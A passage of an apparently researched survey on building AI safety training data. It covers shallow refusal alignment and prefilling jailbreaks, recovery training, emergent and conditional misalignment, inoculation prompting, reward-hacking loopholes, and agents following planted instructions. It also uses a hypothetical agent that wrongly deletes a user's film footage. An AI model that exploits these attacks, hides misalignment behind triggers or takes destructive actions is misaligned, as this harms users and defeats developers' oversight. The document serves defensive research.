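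If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.01, the safe controller is at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task as the other. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, the factor is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations the safe controller was always more sensitive, even where the theorem's conditions didn't hold. The theorem covers disturbances but not forbidden zones, and sensitivity is a stand-in for how hard a task is to learn. The theorem makes the experimental results less surprising, but it doesn't show that every kind of precaution transfers badly.

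### The first few words of a refusal

Safety fine-tuning shows language models dangerous situations by pairing harmful requests with refusals, but it teaches them less about what to do once an answer has begun badly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the answer. It compared Llama 2 and Gemma with their versions from before safety training, using a set of harmful answers. Each model's predictions differed strongly from those of its earlier version at the start of an answer and much less later on.

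A model can look mostly safe just by starting its answers with a refusal. Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests, and Gemma to 85.4%. When researchers made the answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% without any further training. The models had learned from ordinary text that people who write such an opening rarely go on to help.

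The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) · p(rest | request, first token)

If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model will almost never give this answer by itself. But if a prefilling attack supplies the first token, the model will continue with the rest of the answer with probability 0.9. The safety-trained Llama 2 complied in 42.1% of cases after five tokens of a compliant opening and in 57.0% after 40.

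A model fine-tuned on recorded refusals gets no practice at recovering from a mistake, because the refusals don't show it what to do after a half-written harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that human writers would hardly ever produce an example that starts to comply and then refuses. Training on the model's own answers doesn't fill this gap. Once the model has learned to begin with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening, so training almost never penalises what it would do after one.

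### Practising recovery

Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples themselves. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 2 on the loss

L = − log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens serve only as input, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The switch to a refusal mid-sentence reads oddly, but the model needs to practise it. The training also included harmless requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

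| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Compliant opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimised by computer and added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated attempts with altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training helped most against the attack it resembled, but it also made the other attacks less effective. In a general test of helpfulness, a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after, only a small drop.

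The bad openings came from another model, so the method is closer to pushing an expert off the path during a demonstration than to DAgger, which uses the learner's own mistakes. A varied sample of nearby deviations still helped a great deal, as it did in the noisy robot demonstrations.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers could still remove refusals from models trained on recovery examples, though in several cases less completely than without those examples. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the original Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. When the researchers limited how far such fine-tuning could shift the model's first five tokens, the rate after the full fine-tuning was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This is further evidence that refusals depend heavily on the opening of the answer, but the limit only works if the developer controls the fine-tuning.

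### Shallow safety training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find the problem in newer models, and have a better idea of its cause. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from a language model's tendency to continue an answer in the way it began. Even before safety training, a model that has written "I cannot" is likely to complete the refusal, so training has little to teach it about the remaining tokens. With the usual loss, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with p = 0.01 therefore gets 99 times the push of one with p = 0.99.

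Their proof assumes that the model predicts later tokens with near certainty. In the two Llama models they measured, the average token probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. Later tokens therefore get a weaker but still substantial training signal, so this can only be part of the explanation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another part: early tokens influence every later prediction, so the loss on later tokens also affects what the model learns about early ones.

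Lyu and colleagues also show that a model can start to refuse and still turn to harmful content well into its answer. They therefore recommend training models to recover from any point in an answer, especially the points where the current model is most likely to continue producing harmful content.

Other training methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages. On its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100, staged training averaged 9.0 across three models, and standard preference training averaged 3.3. The staged models also resisted prefilling attacks better.

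*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of safety training over the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe to match, which shows that the reply depended on the decision. A wrong decision is therefore likely to produce a wrong reply.

Most of this evidence comes from a limited range of open-weight models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that refusals in some models depend on a small part of the network, but warns that this doesn't mean safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

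### Recognising harm without acting on it

Missing examples may not explain why a pretrained language model gives harmful answers, because its training text already includes a great deal about crime, poison and accidents. The model may be able to recognise that an answer is harmful and still fail to stop. If so, it needs to learn to act on that information rather than learn the consequences.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this objection. Partway through an answer, the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the network's internal activity there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly this activity differed from that in a harmless one, so the model was getting better at recognising the harm as it produced more of it. The signal was much weaker at the last word the model had written. But as in the pretraining experiments,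 a clear internal signal doesn't necessarily guide the model's behaviour.

More direct evidence comes from refusals that disappear and return. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models extra safety training until they refused every request in a harmful test set. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Afterwards, a Llama model that had been trained on 256 safety examples gave harmful answers to 85.7% of the requests, and another trained on about 10,000 did so for 59.6%. Results for the Qwen models were similar.

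Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and it took 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples can't contain much information about the many kinds of harm in the test, so the models must have kept most of what they needed to recognise it, unless they had started refusing more requests of every kind. The researchers checked for side effects mainly with tests of knowledge and reading, and a model can do well on those even if it refuses harmless requests.

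They also found that the internal signal for refusing was still present after the ordinary fine-tuning, but that a stronger signal for complying now outweighed it. This fits their view that the fine-tuning had broken the link between recognition and refusal, not the recognition itself. Two of their other results are weaker support than they seem:

- Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the final layer's activity almost directly determines the next token, so a result close to 100% was to be expected.
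- Starting the answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 85.7% to about 35% in one model and from 59.6% to 2% in the other. But Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in models without any safety training, so it doesn't require an intact ability to recognise harm.

The objection is therefore strong for harms that people have written about at length. A model that already recognises these harms needs practice in stopping, including after it has started to respond badly, and a few hundred examples or fewer can make a large difference. Descriptions of the harms' consequences would add little.

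Fine-tuning on safe behaviour works much less well where the danger isn't common knowledge. The office agent could not learn from general reading that its company wants a notice before it saves a deal worth more than $5,000. The robots' hazards fall in between, since a general-purpose model recognised most of them but not the danger of throwing away a gold ring. Ten more examples of refusing other hazards would probably not have taught it that. It would need an example of that kind of loss, or a rule against it.

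## How should bad actions appear in safety training data?

Developers should usually put a bad action in the part of a training example that the model only reads, and train the model to write what should come next, such as the consequence, a judgement or a repair. Training a model to write the bad action is riskier because the behaviour can spread to unrelated subjects, and some remedies hide it from ordinary tests instead of removing it.

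### One deleted folder, written four ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 GB on a nearly full laptop. The agent finds a 15 GB cache of downloads that the computer can fetch again, and a 25 GB folder called "old_renders". It deletes the folder, which holds footage for a film the user has to deliver on Friday. A backup from the night before contains most of the footage.

A developer can turn this incident into at least four kinds of training example. In each of them, the loss is

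L = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The developer sets mₜ to 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and to 0 for tokens that are only context.

| Form | Context only | Tokens the model learns to produce | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-only demonstration | The request and the folder sizes | Clear the cache, then ask whether the user still needs "old_renders" | None directly, though it makes the deletion less likely |
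| Next-state prediction | The request, the folder sizes and the command that deletes "old_renders" | 25 GB more free space, then missing footage when the user opens the film | What the action leads to |
| Labelled contrast | The request, both possible actions and their results | A verdict that deleting is much worse, with the reason | How bad the result is |
| Recovery | The request, the deletion and the first sign of trouble | Stop deleting, tell the user, restore the backup, and report what is still missing | What to do after the mistake |

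In the next-state example, a successful deletion looks like a good result at first, because the computer reports no error and shows the extra free space the user asked for. A record of only one step, as in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, would leave out the harm. To include it, the record would have to continue until the user opens the film, or someone would have to add the harm by hand.

In the recovery example, the deletion must be excluded from the loss. Otherwise the model learns to delete the folder and then apologise. The training set should also include a version without a backup. In that version, the agent stops writing to the disk, since new files can overwrite deleted ones, and tells the user at once. An agent that has only practised successful restorations might promise to recover files that can't be recovered.

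### Training on text labelled good or bad

Labels can also go before the bad action, and then the model does learn to write it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues pretrained models of 124 million parameters on text in which each sentence followed a "good" or "bad" marker, chosen using an automatic scorer. The models learned to predict both kinds of sentence. When generating text, they started from the "good" marker.

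The team tried this with offensive text, personal information and badly formatted computer code. For offensive text, the average offensiveness score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labelling. The labelled models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding. Labelling throughout pretraining always worked better than labelling only the last 10%, and usually better than labelling only the last half.

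However, the models can still produce the bad behaviour. When the researchers prompted them with the "bad" marker, they tended to write toxic text. An agent trained on labelled deletions would similarly learn to delete the folder under one label and to ask first under the other, so the developer would have to keep users and attackers from supplying the wrong label.

Labels can also describe text without judging it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models with each document's web address placed before its text. Prompting a model with Wikipedia's address then made its writing less toxic, and the effect was larger than in a model trained without addresses. Maini and colleagues' harm tags are a version of this method that labels only unsafe text.

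### Learning what to avoid

Sometimes a developer has clear records of accidents but no expert demonstrations. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, train a policy to avoid the behaviour in such records. They don't use bad examples strictly alone, because the method also draws on recordings of unknown quality. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham's *UNIQ* (2024), an earlier paper on the same problem, works as follows:

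1. For each state and action, estimate the ratio between its share of the bad recordings and its share of the unlabelled ones. If deleting a user's folder makes up 4% of the steps in the bad recordings and 1% in the unlabelled ones, the ratio is 4.
2. Learn a reward that is low where this ratio is high, taking later steps into account.
3. Clone the unlabelled recordings, giving more weight to actions with better long-term reward.

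The tests used simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. For the results below, the unlabelled data contained 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe recordings. Each cell shows the reward followed by the safety cost.

| Task | Cloning the unlabelled data | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 27.1 / 48.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 29.2 / 118.7 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
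| Car robot, press buttons | 21.0 / 191.4 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

UNIQ was much safer in all three, but it lost most of the reward on the button tasks. The unsafe recordings of those tasks had much higher rewards than the safe ones, so avoiding the unsafe behaviour left few rewarding actions to copy. A disk-cleaning agent could have the same problem, since it can avoid every accident by never deleting anything.

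Good demonstrations show a model what to do instead of a bad action. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines good and bad demonstrations. Its method performed well with only one bad demonstration and improved as more were added.

### Adding corrections to imitation

Labelling a whole recording as bad also condemns its sensible steps, a limitation that Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, collect feedback on individual actions instead and add a term to the imitation loss:

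total loss = imitation loss + α · Σₐ π(a | s) · log τ(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives an action, averaged over the recorded states, and α sets the strength of the correction. If a person marks an action as bad, τ is 10 for that action and 1 for the others. With α = 1, the added penalty is about 2.3 times the probability of the bad action.

A single negative mark weakens the imitation of a mistake but doesn't cancel it. Suppose the deletion is the only action recorded in some state. Cloning alone would push its probability π towards 1. With one negative mark, the total loss is −log π + 2.3π, which is lowest at π = 0.43. Repeated criticism lowers the probability further, and good recordings of similar states give the policy a better action to imitate.

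Poole and Lee tested navigation and walking tasks with 10 to 50 good demonstrations and 50 imperfect ones. Corrections reduced the share of steps that broke a rule by up to 92% on a navigation task where a person gave the feedback, and by up to 98% on a swimming task where a program gave it. The program generated its feedback from the same rule violations that the test counted, so the 92% is the better guide to what human feedback can achieve.

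Removing the positive feedback made almost no difference on the navigation tasks, so most of the benefit came from marking mistakes. The imperfect recordings still had to overlap with good behaviour. On a second navigation task, where these recordings rarely followed the right path, the largest reduction was 67%. When only a fifth of the imperfect recordings had feedback, the policy was barely better than one trained without any feedback.

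### Repairing the agent's own failures

Recorded accidents may not resemble the mistakes a particular agent makes, so *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from the agent's own failures. Its method, FATE, gives the agent its failed run and a checking program's scores, and prompts it to propose eight corrected runs. The program resets the environment, carries out each proposal and scores it for security, usefulness, unnecessary refusal and valid tool use.

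A proposal must first reach minimum scores on the last three. On harmless tasks, for example, the minimum is 0.7 for usefulness and 0.8 for avoiding unnecessary refusal. FATE then discards any proposal if another does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The agent trains on the best of those that remain. It sees the failed run as context, but the loss covers only the accepted repair. The agent then goes through a round of reinforcement learning with the same scores.

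The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks it hadn't trained on. In the first two columns, an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads while working for a user. The last column uses openly harmful requests.

| Training | Followed planted instructions | Completed the user's task | Carried out harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
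| Imitating the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Repairs without checking | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs from a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Training the agent to imitate the failures made it worse, but training it on checked repairs of the same failures made it better. Choosing repairs for security alone made the agent nearly as safe as the full method did, but task success was about 11 points lower. The full method also raised success on harmless tasks from 74.2% to 83.6%, so the agent wasn't just refusing more.

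Planted instructions still succeeded more than half the time. A filter that limited the agent's tools reached 55.2% without any training, but the agent then completed only 31.2% of its tasks. Any harm the checking program misses can also get into the training data.

FATE also doesn't teach recovery in the sense of restoring the deleted folder. Each repair starts from the original environment, so an accepted repair shows how to free the disk space without deleting "old_renders". Teaching the agent to restore the folder would require starting the repair with the folder already deleted.

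### When bad behaviour spreads

The main reason not to train a model to write bad actions is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow bad training data causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues observed this after training GPT-4o on insecure code. The model gave bad answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, which they selected afterwards because the answers showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

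Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run.

Other data can have stronger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on harmless but odd tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some broad misalignment.

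The newest replication, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. To rule out other explanations, it left out questions on the subject of the training data and checked whether the models had become less capable. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the prompts alone did not cause it. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so a single score can hide the behaviour a developer cares about. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, which is a weakness given how much Schreiber and Goldstein's runs varied.

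Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues describe three explanations: the training strengthens a "bad character" the model had already learned, the model picks up the intention implied by the data, or the training process itself causes the effect. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports the second explanation. In it, training on the same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

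Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reversed the misalignment. When Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length, most of this apparent recovery disappeared.

Stopping training early may help. In Schreiber and Goldstein's affected runs, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before misalignment became statistically detectable. But misalignment could be present before it is detectable, and under adversarial prompts one early-stopped model behaved like its fully trained version. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

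Recordings of an agent that quietly deletes files resemble insecure code, since in both cases the assistant harms a trusting user without warning. Until a developer has tested such data, it is sensible to assume that training on it could lead the model to behave badly in other situations. Excluding the deletion from the loss should reduce this risk, but bad examples can also affect a model through its context. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which examples of bad medical or security advice in a prompt led to broad misalignment 2–17% of the time, without any training.

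### Mixing in good data can hide the problem

Diluting bad examples with good ones can leave misalignment that standard questions rarely reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. With the template, some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

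In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the Python template fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template. A safety test that doesn't resemble the bad training examples can therefore miss what the model learned from them.

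### Changing the instruction

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the bad behaviour in the training data but adds an instruction to produce it. The developer removes the instruction at deployment. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". After they removed the instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

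Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. Suppose a model assigns a bad answer a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.5, the loss starts at about 0.7, so training has less loss to reduce.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", a method called inoculation, greatly reduced broad misalignment from datasets of insecure code, cheating on tests and unpopular tastes. An instruction that mentioned the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that left them out did not. The models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. Inoculation limited the spread of the behaviour but didn't remove it from the original task, so it would be a poor way to stop an agent from deleting folders.

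In a different setting, inoculation did suppress the original behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used it on two Qwen models that could cheat on a number puzzle by exploiting a loophole in the test. The models cheated almost every time when given the instruction from training, and almost never without it.

Inoculation depends on an instruction that brings out the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail, perhaps because the original models refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings before settling on one that told the model to play a wicked adviser. An instruction can also be too strong. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a small experiment with traits such as playfulness and brevity, in which training sometimes pushed a trait below its starting level.

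Telling the model in advance may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from cheating on its training tasks. The paper also gives an example of a direct instruction that tells the model the purpose of the training run is to find loopholes and asks it to exploit them.

The training instruction can also become a cue for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" instruction while training it on insecure code. It later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They also trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, some with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. Models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when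 the question used the format of the training data. Most of the models trained with it did so in 1% of answers or fewer, but giving them the instruction again raised the rate to almost 100%. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the behaviour.

Training on the model's own answers can reduce this side effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. When another model had written the wrong answers, the same instruction later led to misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and harmless or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. Using the model's own wrong answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

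Inoculation may also make a model more willing to misbehave when someone explicitly asks it to, as happened with two of six models in other settings, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). It therefore makes most sense when a developer can't take the bad actions out of the loss, for example because a model discovers cheating during reinforcement learning.

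### Making the choices in order

**Developers should filter training data first if the harm depends on rare knowledge.** Experiments support this for dangerous biology. Filtering would not help with the deleted folder, because the agent needs to know how to delete files. Experiments with robots and software agents also support removing bad actions from plain imitation data if nothing marks them as bad.

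**The bad records that remain should be labelled, step by step where possible.** The results on labelled robot data and on feedback for individual actions support detailed labels. The bad steps should also stay in the context. Tests on coding agents, refusals and FATE's repairs support keeping them, but none measured whether this prevents emergent misalignment, so the advice is an inference for that purpose.

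**Training data should show consequences that the model can't be expected to know.** A general-purpose model knows that deleting files can lose work, but not that a particular user keeps current footage in a folder called "old_renders". A rule to ask before deleting anything the computer can't recreate may be enough to prevent that loss. If the agent has to choose between several risky options, it also needs to know what each leads to and how bad that is. Experiments show that training on outcomes improves agents' task performance. It may also help prevent unfamiliar accidents, but that is an inference from those results.

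**Training data should include examples of recovering from mistakes if mistakes will still happen and the agent can limit the damage.** Tests in robotics and on half-written harmful answers support this. It is an inference that the same approach would work for teaching agents to stop, report a mistake and restore files. For actions that can't be undone, the examples should focus on checking before acting.

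No share of bad examples has proved best across tasks, so a developer has to find one by experiment. One reasonable design is to train with 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% bad examples, keeping the total number of examples and training steps fixed. A second series should keep the number of good examples fixed, to show whether any drop in performance comes from the bad examples or from having fewer good ones. Each share needs several runs, because Schreiber and Goldstein's results differed between runs of the same model. Intermediate shares need testing too, because Dubiński and colleagues found more misalignment on some questions at a middling share than at a higher one.

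The best share is then the one with the fewest accidents among those that keep success on harmless tasks above a set minimum. Selecting repairs by minimum scores worked well in FATE, but it is an inference that the same rule would work for choosing a share.

### Testing the result

Matched cases show whether the agent recognises the danger or has only become reluctant to act. In one version of the disk task, the "old_renders" folder holds files that the computer can recreate, while in the other it holds the only copy of the footage. The request, the folder's size and the delete command are the same, so the agent has to look inside to tell the cases apart. It should delete the folder in the first case and ask in the second. *HazardArena* has used paired scenes like this with robots.

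A second set of tests should start after the agent has deleted the folder, once with a backup and once without. The tester can then check whether the agent stops, tells the truth about what it did and restores what it can. Ordinary tests can't show this if the agent never deletes the folder in them. Qi and colleagues' tests also start after something has gone wrong, with half-written harmful answers, but tests of file recovery would be new.

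Over-refusal checks should include requests that sound dangerous but are fine, such as "Delete old_renders, I have another copy". An agent that refuses this request has learned to avoid the word "delete". These checks matter because training on failures made Xu and colleagues' world model reject more of the actions that would have succeeded.

All of these tests should use both ordinary wording and the format of the bad training examples, including any labels or inoculation instructions. Dubiński and colleagues' results directly support this. Rare failures can also take many trials to detect. An agent that deletes the wrong folder 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent trials without an accident, and a 5% chance of getting through 300.
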